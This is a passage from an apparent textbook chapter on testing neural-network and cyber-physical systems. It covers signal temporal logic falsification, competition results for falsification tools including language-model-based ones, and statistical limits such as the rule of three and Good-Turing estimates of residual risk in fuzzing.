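These rules provide little evidence about a neural network. A handful of inputs can run all of a network's code, however many mistakes the network makes. The code that multiplies the matrices may be correct while the weights produce the wrong answer. Measuring coverage of neurons instead of lines doesn't solve the problem, because developers can't trace a neuron to a requirement as they can a piece of code. If a test suite leaves a pair of neurons uncovered, developers usually can't tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the pair is unnecessary.

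The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning put more weight on the data and the network's behaviour. It proposed that developers define the system's operating conditions and show that their data represent them. Developers would also test the trained network against its requirements and check that it keeps working despite small changes or adverse conditions. Gaps in coverage of operating conditions are easier to interpret. If a runway detector has to work in rain at night and the test data contain no such images, the developers know what to collect.

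## Testing neural-network controllers against requirements on physical systems

A network that controls a vehicle or other machine acts many times a second, so a single wrong output can be harmless. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and its controller starts braking one 0.05-second step too late. The car stops one metre further on, which doesn't matter if it had ten metres to spare.

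Errors too small to notice can do more damage if they add up. Suppose the controller always accelerates the car by 0.1 m/s² more than it should, and nothing corrects this. After 20 seconds, the car is going 2 m/s too fast and is ½ × 0.1 × 20² = 20 metres ahead of where it should be.

Testing each output separately would catch the late braking but probably miss the steady error. Testers of control systems therefore record a whole run of the controller and the physical system, and check it against a requirement on physical quantities such as distance and speed. The search for a run that violates the requirement is called falsification.

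### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. It combines comparisons, such as "the distance is above 2 m", with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". "Always" and "eventually" apply to a time window, such as the first five seconds.

STL also gives every recorded run a robustness value, ρ, which is the margin by which the whole run meets the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). This is different from network robustness, a network's ability to keep its output correct when its input changes slightly.

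| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x is above c | x − c |
| x is below c | c − x |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the lowest ρ(A) in the time window |
| eventually A | the highest ρ(A) in the time window |

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B).

Suppose a robot has to stay more than 2 m away from a person for 5 seconds. The value of a run is then the smallest distance between them during the run, minus 2. The table gives the distance in metres at each second of three runs.

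| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Run 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 3 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

Run 3 is a counterexample. Run 2 passes but came closer to failing than run 1, so it is a better place to continue the search. If the robot also had to get more than 3 m away at some point between seconds 3 and 5, run 1 would score 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 on this second requirement and run 2 would score 2.9 − 3 = −0.1.

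Whether a run meets a requirement can depend on the time window as well as the limit. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. In one run, the car reached 119.6 within the 20 seconds and passed 120 shortly afterwards, so it met the requirement, with a value of 0.42. With the throttle fully open throughout, the car reached 120.2 within the 20 seconds and violated the requirement, with a value of −0.21.

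Requirements can also be nested. In a common benchmark, a neural network controls a magnet that floats above a coil. Whenever the magnet's distance from its target position exceeds the allowed error, it has to come within that error in at most 2 seconds and then stay there for 1 second. This requirement has an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always". The allowed error is 0.005 plus 3% of the target value, or 0.065 for a target of 2.

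### Mixed units

A robustness value has the units of the quantity it comes from, which causes trouble if a requirement combines several quantities. For example, if a car has to stay more than 2 m from the car ahead and drive slower than 50 km/h, one robustness value is in metres and the other is in km/h.

| | Smallest distance | Top speed | ρ with speed in km/h | ρ with speed in m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
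| Run A | 2.6 m | 30 km/h | min(0.6, 20) = 0.6 | min(0.6, 5.6) = 0.6 |
| Run B | 2.8 m | 49 km/h | min(0.8, 1) = 0.8 | min(0.8, 0.28) = 0.28 |

With speeds in km/h, run B appears safer than run A even though run B almost broke the speed limit, because the score reflects the distance rather than the speed. With speeds in m/s, run A appears safer. The choice of units never changes whether a run passes, but it can send the search in the wrong direction.

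The effect can be much larger when a requirement includes engine speed. One requirement for the simulated car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. The value of a run is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the highest car speed. If the engine peaks at 4,500 revolutions per minute, the value is 1,500 at almost any car speed.

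The tool ForeSee avoids such comparisons by computing numbers only along a chosen branch of the requirement and treating the other parts as true or false. It tries different branches and concentrates on the promising ones.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for this requirement from a yearly competition between falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations. Random inputs violated the requirement in all ten attempts, after 472 simulations on average, and ForeSee needed 252. ARIsTEO, which minimises the ordinary robustness value on an approximate model of the car, succeeded in only four attempts. Ordinary robustness values gave ARIsTEO no advantage over random inputs here, although the tools also differ in other ways.

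### How the search works

A falsification tool can't search over every possible input signal, so the tester first describes the signals with a few numbers. For the simulated car, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose values for the numbers, including the starting state if it can vary.
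2. Turn them into complete input signals by filling in the times between the settings.
3. Simulate the controller and the physical system together and record the run.
4. Compute the robustness value. If it is negative, save the input as a counterexample and stop.
5. Otherwise, give the value to an optimiser, which chooses new numbers, and go back to step 2.

This is close to the fuzzing loop, with the robustness value in place of coverage. The main practical difference is that simulating a vehicle takes much longer than running a small program, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need. A typical limit is about a thousand simulations rather than several million.

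How the signals are described also limits what the search can find. With three brake settings in 50 seconds, no test can include a quick tap on the brake.

Many later tools build on two Matlab toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011). *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) uses the loop above with Breach. S-TaLiRo offers several optimisers, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a local optimum. In *ARCH-COMP 2020* (Ernst and colleagues, 2020), the S-TaLiRo team combined simulated annealing with a local search for one difficult benchmark.

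No optimiser is guaranteed to find the lowest robustness value. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out that no algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether it meets its requirement. Reachability analysis, which computes limits on the states a system can reach, can prove that some of these systems do.

Neural networks made falsification harder. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tested four established methods on systems with neural-network controllers, and all four failed on several of those systems.

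### Systems with a camera

A camera adds too many possible inputs for an ordinary search, since a colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) therefore splits the problem in two. Its example is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network recognises an obstacle in the camera image.

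They first replace the network with two imaginary ones, one always right and one always wrong. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and the test lasts 4 seconds. The car stops after 10 m with the first network, but drives 40 m with the second, which never recognises the obstacle.

| Distance to the obstacle | Perfect network | Always-wrong network |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 m | Collision | Collision |
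| 10 to 40 m | No collision | Collision |
| More than 40 m | No collision | No collision |

Only the middle row depends on the network, so Dreossi and colleagues look for recognition errors there. They vary just three numbers instead of individual pixels: the car's position on the road, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the image. If the network misses the car in one of these images, a falsification tool runs the complete system to check whether the error leads to a violation.

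The method can miss failures, because a network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong could do worse than the imaginary networks that are always right or always wrong. For example, a controller that repeatedly switches between braking and accelerating might lose control at a distance where both imaginary networks are safe. The simplification causes no false alarms, though, because every counterexample comes from the complete system with the real network.

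Dreossi and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread images each. AlexNet recognised cars more reliably in either lane than in the middle of the road, possibly because its training data contained few cars there. Inception-v3 recognised more cars overall but missed one that was close to the camera and towards the left, although it recognised the car in similar images.

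### FalsifAI and coverage of the controller

A search that only follows the robustness value can get stuck. *FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) added coverage of the network to avoid this. Guo and colleagues describe the tool as having two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of input signals and chooses the next one by coverage, and the inner loop alters that signal to lower the robustness value.

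Ordinary neuron coverage does not account for time, so the researchers defined eight coverage criteria for whole runs. Some record whether a neuron is active at a given moment, some record whether it stays active for a minimum time, and others record how its output rises or falls.

In tests on three systems with six requirements and 18 neural-network controllers, FalsifAI found violations significantly more often than conventional falsification. It also did better overall than a simpler version that replaced the network criteria with a measure of how much of the input range the tests had covered, but not on every controller. Some of FalsifAI's advantage over conventional falsification may therefore come from more varied inputs rather than from information about the neurons.

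### Learned models of the physical system

If a simulation is slow, learning an approximate model from a few runs and searching that model for failures can save time. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) does this with a tool called FalConN.

A small network learns how fast the state changes for a given state and input. FalConN then looks for a short formula that behaves like this network, because an optimiser can work with a formula more easily. The optimiser calculates an input that should make the robustness value as low as possible, and FalConN tries it on the original system. If the original system doesn't fail, FalConN adds the run to the training data and starts again. In one example, the formula predicted a robustness value of −2.13 and the original system's value was −2.014.

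Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the floating magnet, allowing at most ten runs after the first. They compared its results with those published for other tools, including FReaK, which also learns an approximate model. The competition has two input formats, one that gives participants some freedom to design the signals and one that is fixed.

| Requirement for the magnet | FalConN | FReaK, flexible format | FReaK, fixed format |
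|---|---|---|---|
| Settles to within about 3% of the target | 3.0 runs | 2.0 runs | 37.2 runs |
| Settles to within about 4% of the target | 2.4 runs | 30.9 runs | 534.0 runs |
| Follows a set course in the first 3 seconds | 4.8 runs | 192.3 runs | 165.3 runs |

These figures are averages over successful attempts. FalConN succeeded in only six of ten attempts on the last requirement, and every other figure averages ten successes.

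FalConN searched a larger set of inputs, so the comparison is less favourable to it than it looks. For the two settling requirements, its counterexamples change the target so often that the magnet has no time to settle. The competition rules that Khandait and colleagues give for this benchmark require at least 3 seconds between changes in the flexible format, and allow only three constant targets in the fixed format. Three seconds is exactly the time the requirement allows for the magnet to return and stay in place. Even a very good controller may fail if the target keeps jumping, so we learn little about this controller's quality from these counterexamples.

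The magnet is also a fairly simple system. FalConN doesn't yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a car with gears.

### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can use the names of the inputs to choose tests, whereas an ordinary optimiser starts with no information about what its numbers mean. If the requirement limits a car's speed and the inputs are called "throttle" and "brake", full throttle and no braking is an obvious first test.

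Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, LLM-Falsifier, uses a language model to propose the next input. The tool gives the model the requirement, the input names, the results of the last ten simulations and the moment that determined the robustness value, such as when the car was fastest.

To see which information helped, they ran a small model, GPT-5 nano, on the requirement that combines engine speed with car speed. Each row of the table adds information to the row above it, and each search could run up to 100 simulations.

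| Information given to the model | Successful attempts | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed numbers and robustness values | 5 of 10 | 60.2 |
| Names and the requirement | 9 of 10 | 50.7 |
| Recorded outputs | 10 of 10 | 14.2 |
| The decisive moment | 10 of 10 | 9.3 |

With the larger model GPT-5 mini, the tool matched or beat the best entrant in the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, its first input succeeded in every attempt.

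Physical knowledge doesn't explain all of these successes. GPT-5 nano also succeeded at once on one of the six, the magnet's course in the first 3 seconds, when it received only unnamed numbers. A simple guess, such as keeping the target constant, may have been enough.

LLM-Falsifier is less dependable than FReaK. In 2025, FReaK found a counterexample to each of the 21 requirements in every attempt, while LLM-Falsifier did so for 15 and never found one for four. It did particularly badly on neural-network controllers. For the magnet's 3% requirement, it found a counterexample in one of ten attempts, whereas random inputs produced one every time.

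LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations and the other tools after 1,500, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Random inputs needed 38.6 simulations on average. If each simulation has a 1 in 38.6 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/38.6)¹⁰⁰, or about 93%.

The language model, GPT-5 mini, also took about 82 seconds per simulation of the car, including the simulation itself, so it is most useful when each simulation is slow or expensive.

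### The 2026 competition

GLLMPro, another tool based on a language model, used GPT-5 in the 2026 competition. The table compares it with random inputs, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. All four used the fixed input format. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | GLLMPro |
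|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (47.9) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (161.0) |
| Magnet settles to within about 3% | 10 (277.2) | 10 (126.6) | 10 (75.9) | 10 (158.2) |
| Magnet settles to within about 4% | 4 (357.8) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 10 (170.1) |

Ψ-TaLiRo is at a disadvantage because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system. GLLMPro did very well on the speed limit, where the names of the inputs suggest the answer, but needed over three times as many simulations as random inputs did on the gear requirement. It was the only one of the four to violate the 4% requirement in every attempt. It needed 170 simulations on average to do so, so LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100 may have been too low for that requirement.

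Khandait and colleagues didn't name a winner, because no tool was best overall and several covered only some of the benchmarks.

The steam condenser shows how much a result can depend on which tools take part. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, has to keep the condenser's pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. In *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait and colleagues, 2025), FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45.1 simulations on average. No tool found one in 2026, when FReaK did not take part.

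A search that finds no violation also gives little idea of how likely it is to have missed one. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) calls this a big problem of the method and proposes using the search to learn a simplified model of the system that testers can examine afterwards.

Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, instead estimates what share of the inputs violate the requirement. For the steam condenser in the flexible format, where FReaK had found violations, Part-X found none and put the share between 0 and 0 with 95% confidence. It gave the same range for a requirement on a row of cars, although it had found violations in nine of ten attempts. The true shares may be tiny, but a reported upper limit of zero doesn't rule out a failure.

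### Confirmed failures in driving and flight

In the row of cars, the tester controls the throttle and brake of the first car, and four others follow it automatically. Each car has to stay more than 7.5 distance units from the next for 50 seconds. Khandait and colleagues list violations found by seven methods, including random search, in the flexible format. An independent program confirmed every violation by checking that the inputs were allowed and that the run violated the requirement. The cars' controllers are conventional algorithms rather than neural networks, but the search treats both the same way.

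For the neural-network controller of the magnet, the program confirmed all of GLLMPro's counterexamples to the two settling requirements.

The evidence for a simulated F-16 fighter jet is weaker because the checking program doesn't yet support this model. The jet's automatic system has to keep it from hitting the ground for 15 seconds, starting from a dive with the nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon. Several tools reported a crash in all ten attempts, and LLM-Falsifier found one with its first input.

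Checking has also revealed disagreements. In one benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO used slightly smaller values, but rounding in the results file changed them to exactly 61.2, so the program rejected the inputs. Some results from the tool FalCAuN failed the check because FalCAuN samples a run only at certain moments and can miss what happens in between. For the magnet, the program rejected several counterexamples from ARIsTEO and ATheNA that people later found to be correct.

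### Errors in the simulator

All of these failures occurred in simulations. A counterexample proves that the simulated system violates the requirement, but the real one may behave differently.

If the simulator's error has a known limit, the robustness value shows which results to trust. Suppose the simulated distance never differs from the real one by more than e metres during a run. The lowest simulated distance then also differs from the lowest real distance by at most e, so

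|ρ(simulated) − ρ(real)| ≤ e

If the error is at most 0.15 m, the robot's run with a value of −0.2 is a real violation, and the run with 0.6 is actually safe. The run with 0.1 could be either.

Such a limit is hard to establish because errors in the simulated forces accumulate. If a simulator overestimates a vehicle's braking by 0.1 m/s², the simulated position is wrong by ½ × 0.1 × 5² = 1.25 m after 5 seconds, which is more than the margin in any of the robot's three runs. The controller may correct part of the error, or it may respond to the wrong position and increase the error.

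Recording the run at intervals adds a smaller error. The competition uses steps of 0.01 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 cm.

Kötz and colleagues note that falsification also works with physical experiments, although these usually cost far more. Testers can reduce the cost by searching in a simulator and repeating only the worst runs on a test track. The track runs remove false alarms but don't find failures that the simulator leaves out, such as a sensor that stops working in heavy rain.

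### Failures that give no warning

The robustness value is a useful guide only if it falls as the search approaches a failure, but it sometimes stays the same until the failure occurs. A car is either in fourth gear or not, so a small change to the throttle often has no effect on the value of a gear requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that this value stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5. With GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the first-gear or fourth-gear requirement. With gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in one of ten attempts.

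In such cases, the form of the input can matter more than the optimiser. In the flexible format, random inputs violated the fourth-gear requirement in three of ten attempts, after 932 simulations on average, whereas in the fixed format they violated it in every attempt, after 48. The fixed format lets the pedals jump to a new position every 5 seconds, and these jumps probably cause more gear shifts than smooth changes do.

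The car that Inception-v3 missed presents a similar problem. If the network recognises the car in all the surrounding images, the braking system works normally there and the robustness value does not indicate a failure nearby, so a search can find the failing region only by chance. If the region covers 2% of the range in each of the three image settings, it makes up 0.02³, or 8 millionths, of the possible combinations, and a thousand random images would have less than a 1% chance of hitting it. So either the region that Dreossi and colleagues found was larger than this, or they were lucky, or many such regions exist.

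Testing the network separately makes such a search faster, because classifying an image takes much less time than simulating a drive. But the search still has no measure of which inputs are closer to causing a failure.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Falsification checks only the requirements someone has written. A robot that never moves can satisfy a requirement to stay 2 m away from a person. If the requirement covers only the first 5 seconds, so can a robot that keeps its distance for that long and then drives into the person. Even a long list of requirements may omit something that seems too obvious to mention.

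Guo and colleagues list having to design requirements by hand as a limitation of this approach. The choices made in turning an informal requirement into a formula can also change the result. For example, "the magnet should settle quickly" could mean within 3% or within 4% of the target. In the 2026 competition, changing 3% to 4% reduced the number of successful attempts with random inputs from ten to four.

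*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* recommends testing several formulas for the same intended requirement and reusing what the tool has learned about the system. Breach can also infer the constants in a requirement from simulated runs, such as the highest speed a car reaches. An engineer can then judge whether that speed is acceptable, but still has to think of checking speed.

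## What can be concluded when testing finds no failure

A fuzzer or falsification tool chooses its inputs to find failures, so a search that finds none doesn't give a failure rate. Tests drawn at random from the conditions of use do put an upper limit on that rate, but the limit is often much higher than is acceptable for a safety-critical system.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails on a random input from its conditions of use. If a tester runs n independent tests, the probability that all of them pass is

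(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were so high that this probability fell below 5%, n passes in a row would be surprising. The tester can therefore rule out such values with 95% confidence. The highest value that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan recommend it for 30 tests or more.

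| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% (9.5% without the approximation) |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A confidence of 95% means that the method gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure probability p. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit in a particular case.

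The tests must be independent and identically distributed, meaning they all come from one distribution and no result influences another test. The system must also stay the same, and the oracle must recognise every failure. Training often gives different results on the same data because the starting weights are random, but the rule still applies if each run draws new weights.

Fuzzing breaks the first condition because each input depends on earlier results. The number of tests would rarely be a problem. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion per project. If these had been random samples of ordinary use, one day without a failure would have put a program's failure probability below about 1.5 in 100 billion. But most were files that no ordinary user would open. To estimate a failure rate,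 a tester can fuzz the system, fix what the fuzzer finds, and then run a separate set of random tests.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation rules commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

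By the rule of three, showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long testers would wait on average to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

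Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test are an exception. If each test takes 0.1 seconds and the system receives ten inputs per second in use, the expected wait for a failure during testing is over a million years. If the system receives one input a month, the wait is 16 days. But Butler and Finelli point out that systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that the tester also needs time to check each answer.

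Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful belief, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Someone who needs an even chance of surviving a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must already be almost that confident before the test begins. A simple design or a good record with similar products can justify some prior confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that even combining such evidence usually fell far short of the most demanding requirements.

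Faster computers have since made large numbers of simulated tests practical. Three billion tests of one millisecond each take about 35 days on a single processor. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this progress but note that it makes doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. If the oracle recognises only a share s of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(s·n), and if it recognises none, no number of tests gives a limit. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that testing has the same numerical limit for all systems, since the feasible amount of evidence differs so much between them.

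### Ninety passes in a row

A similar calculation can test whether most training runs finish within a certain time. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, describe a version based on the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. Suppose a share θ of all runs stays below a chosen time. The probability that K runs in a row stay below it is then θᴷ. If every run stays below it, the probability is 1. The second hypothesis therefore predicts the results 1/θᴷ times as well, and this ratio reaches a required value B when

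K ≥ log B / log(1/θ)

With θ = 0.95 and B = 100, which counts as very strong evidence, the number of passes needed is 4.605 / 0.0513 = 89.8, rounded up to 90. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01, we can conclude from 90 passes, with 99% confidence, that at least 95% of runs stay below the chosen time. The rule of three uses the same calculation at a different confidence level.

If the chosen time is the longest observed before the test, we can conclude that at least 95% of runs stay below it. Up to one run in 20 could still take longer, and the test puts no limit on how much longer. The test is therefore a rather weak baseline for predictions of worst-case training times.

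Sorting ten numbers with insertion sort shows the difference between bounding most inputs and bounding the worst one. Only 209 of the 3.6 million possible orderings need more than 41 swaps. If the highest count so far is 41, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the next 90 random orderings will need more. A tester can then correctly conclude that at least 95% of orderings need no more than 41 swaps, but the worst one needs 45.

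Even after a long series of passes, more testing may well find a slower run. If 200 running times are independent, identically distributed and all different, the longest is equally likely to be in the first 100 or the second 100. So after 100 runs, there is an even chance that the next 100 will include one slower than all of the first 100.

The tester also has to choose the time limit before the 90 runs begin. Someone who raises the limit after every new maximum and restarts the count will eventually see 90 passes in a row, but will have had many chances to get them by luck. Baez and colleagues tried a stopping rule with the same weakness, which ends a search after 100 inputs without a new maximum. The rule also relies on the inputs being independent, and a fuzzer's inputs are not.

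### Testing as the discovery of species

People often decide from experience when to stop fuzzing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each researcher decided.

Böhme proposes borrowing methods from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest sees only some of the species, but can use the rare ones in the sample to estimate how many others remain. In testing, each input is an insect, and its species is the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code. The residual risk is the probability that the next input will reveal a new behaviour or, more narrowly, a failure.

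The standard estimate for new behaviours comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to wartime codebreaking. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once in n inputs, the estimated probability that the next input will show a new one is

f₁ / n

To see why, imagine removing one of the n inputs and treating it as the next one. Its behaviour would be new only if no other input had shown it, and this is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs. If a million inputs include 40 behaviours seen exactly once, the estimate is 40 / 1,000,000 = 0.00004, or about one new behaviour per 25,000 inputs.

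If no input has failed so far, the chance that the next input causes an error is at most the chance that it produces a new behaviour, provided the tester counts a failing run as a different behaviour from a successful run on the same path. Any error would then be a new behaviour. The tester can estimate the chance of a new behaviour as f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs tested and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. This argument requires independent, identically distributed inputs and an oracle that recognises the error, because an unrecognised error may already be among the behaviours seen. Also, f₁/n is only an estimate, with no safety margin for random variation. It is zero if every behaviour seen has occurred at least twice, but that doesn't prove that no new behaviours remain.

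Under the same conditions, the rule of three gives a smaller upper bound on the failure probability. After a million passed tests, this bound is 0.000003, less than a tenth of the Good-Turing estimate. But counting behaviours also shows how much of the program's behaviour the tests have not yet revealed, including code in which the oracle might not recognise an error.

The estimate becomes much too high if the tester counts individual pieces of code, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input takes a long new path and raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3 / 100 = 0.03.

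The proposed estimate of the probability of finding new code was tested on eight programs with a fuzzer that did not adapt to its results. For the database SQLite, the actual probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The proposed estimate fell below this level after 7.2 minutes, and the usual estimate after 356 minutes. As an estimate of the chance of finding a bug, the proposed estimate was still much too high on four programs with known bugs, with average errors between 39 and 348 times the measured risk. Most new code doesn't contain a bug, so a bound based on finding new code is cautious but loose.

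### Fuzzers that adapt to their results

When a fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code, its probability of finding an error changes during the search. Researchers call this adaptive bias. For example, random inputs almost never crash the toy program that fails on "HI!". But once the fuzzer has kept an input that begins with "HI", replacing the third character at random causes a crash one time in 256. The many harmless inputs tried before then give almost no information about the risk afterwards.

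In his first experiments with AFL, Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well despite this bias and improved as the search continued. However, the later *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzers were substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop when a search many times longer was needed to reach the allowed risk.

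One correction makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer now chooses that seed. Suppose an old seed has produced a million inputs, with 10 behaviours seen once, and a new seed has produced 1,000 inputs, with 20. If the fuzzer now chooses each seed half the time, the corrected estimate is

0.5 × 10/1,000,000 + 0.5 × 20/1,000 ≈ 0.01

Combining all the inputs would give 30 / 1,001,000, or about 0.00003, which would underestimate how much remains to be found from the new seed because it includes the old seed's results.

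Lee and Böhme tested this correction on adaptive fuzzers. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and counting inputs instead of pieces of code reduced this to about 33 times. For SQLite, the error fell from a factor of about 28 to 2.3, but for the compression library Zlib it stayed at about 600. Estimates that are too high waste computing time. Another method, which restarts its count whenever the fuzzer finds something new, gave estimates that were typically more than 2,000 times too low, an error that can make a program appear safe.

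In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) try to remove the bias by assembling non-adaptive searches from parts of an adaptive one. They use the assembled searches to predict how quickly the fuzzer will find new code later.

Other recent work estimates the total amount of code that a fuzzer could ever reach. These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true total for most real programs, a problem that *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) set out to address. One proposed rule is to wait until the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, on the theory that adaptive bias is small by then. If there were 1,000 equally likely pieces and each input reached one, this would happen after about 2,000 inputs. About 271 pieces would have been reached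 once, 271 twice and 135 never, so the number reached once would be a safe upper limit on the number still missing.

Some parts of a real program are harder to reach than others, so the rule may fail. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test it in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will compare adaptive and non-adaptive fuzzers on real programs, and also use artificial programs where they know exactly how much code is reachable.

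### Different conditions and deliberate attacks

A limit on the failure probability applies only to the conditions the tests represent. Suppose a driving network fails on 10% of snowy drives and never on others. Testers sample 10,000 drives in a region where one drive in 10,000 is snowy. There is a 90% chance that every test passes. If they all pass, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.03%. That limit is correct for the region tested, where the true failure rate is 0.001%. In a region where 20% of drives are snowy, the same network fails on 2% of drives, 67 times the limit.

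The old tests still give a limit on the failure rate if the tester knows how much the conditions have changed. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as it was in the tests, the limit becomes 3r/n. Snow is 2,000 times as common in the second region, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 60%, which is too high to be useful. If the tests left out a condition, they provide no limit for it.

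Finding no failures in the tested components doesn't show that untested components are free of them. GitHub describes a library that came by default with the document viewers Evince and Papers on millions of systems, but that OSS-Fuzz didn't test. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so tests that the old network passed don't count as tests of the new one.

An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion causes a failure, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Böhme therefore limits the assurance from fuzzing to attackers with resources similar to or fewer than the tester's. A better method of finding failures can matter even more than resources.

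In the earlier example of a digit image, all 784 pixels had weights of the same size w. Suppose a linear classifier's score for the image is 200εw above the point at which the label changes, and each test moves each pixel up or down by ε at random. The probability that a test changes the label is less than 1 in 100 billion, so 3 billion tests would almost certainly all pass. A tester using the rule of three would then correctly conclude that the failure probability is below one in a billion. But a single gradient step lowers the score by 784εw, so an attacker who knows the weights can change the label on the first attempt.

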